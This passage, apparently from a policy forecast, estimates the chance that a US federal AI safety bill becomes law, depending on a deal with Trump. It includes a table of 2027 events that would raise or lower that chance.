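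A deal with Trump raises three of the four estimates. If he says he will sign a bill, Republican senators can vote for it without defying him, and negotiators know which text he will accept. The House estimate stays the same because a deal would probably gain Republican votes and lose some progressive ones.

If there is a 30% chance of a deal, the bill's chance of becoming law is 0.3 × 66% + 0.7 × 7%, or about 25%. With a 15% chance of a deal it is about 16%, and with a 50% chance about 36%. Each ten-point increase in the chance of a deal adds almost six points to the bill's chance, so the chance of a deal matters more in this example than any detail of Senate procedure.

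Good outcomes at the different stages tend to occur together, so treating the stages as independent gives the wrong answer. Averaging the two columns first, with a 30% weight on the deal, and then multiplying the averages gives 18% instead of 25%. The opposite mistake is to look only at the final stage and treat Trump's chance of signing as the bill's chance of becoming law.

The figures also depend heavily on the bill. A ban on superintelligence would have a far lower chance in every row. A bill limited to confidential incident reports might have a good chance in the Senate even without a deal. The chance of a law that works would also be lower than the 25% chance of enactment. If the Commerce Department had an even chance of carrying out the law's main duties before Trump leaves office, the chance of a working law would be about 12%.

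### Signs to watch in 2027

Hearings and the number of new bills are weak signs that a bill will become law, because Democrats can hold hearings and introduce bills without Republican help. Saxena reported on 3 December that Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a single "mega" bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. Many similar announcements will follow in January. The events below should change an estimate more, although several of their dates could move.

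| Date | Event | Raises the chance of a law | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Trahan reintroduces the FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and other Republicans sponsor the new text | Only Democrats sponsor it |
| 31 January | Deadline for minimum standards under the accord | A company misses it | Every company meets it, and officials say no law is needed |
| About 12 February | The White House task force's 120 days end | It recommends legislation | It recommends only voluntary measures |
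| February or March | Congress negotiates government funding | The package includes a small AI measure | Leaders refuse all AI measures |
| Spring | The White House issues a statement before a House vote | It objects to particular clauses | It says that Trump himself intends to veto the bill |
| Spring or summer | The House votes on a frontier safety bill | 50 or more Republicans vote yes | Fewer than 28 do |
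| May to July | Committees and the House work on the defence bill | An AI amendment passes with Republican votes | Leaders keep AI amendments out |
| By 30 September | Senators negotiate before the funding deadline | Four Republicans publicly commit to a text | Hawley is still the only likely vote |
| December | Negotiators finish the defence bill | The AI rules are in the final text | They drop the rules in private talks |

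The proposed Senate select committee would be a good sign if senators gave it a deadline and let it send a bill to the floor. If they asked it only to study the subject, the committee could give everyone a reason to wait until 2028.

If Trump vetoed the first AI bill in the spring, the estimated chance of an AI bill becoming law should fall, but not close to zero, because he has described his vetoes as a prelude to making deals. His reasons in the veto message would matter more than the veto itself. Democrats could try again with a second bill if he objected only to particular clauses. If he opposed placing any legal duty on AI developers, they would have to find the votes for an override or wait for the next president.
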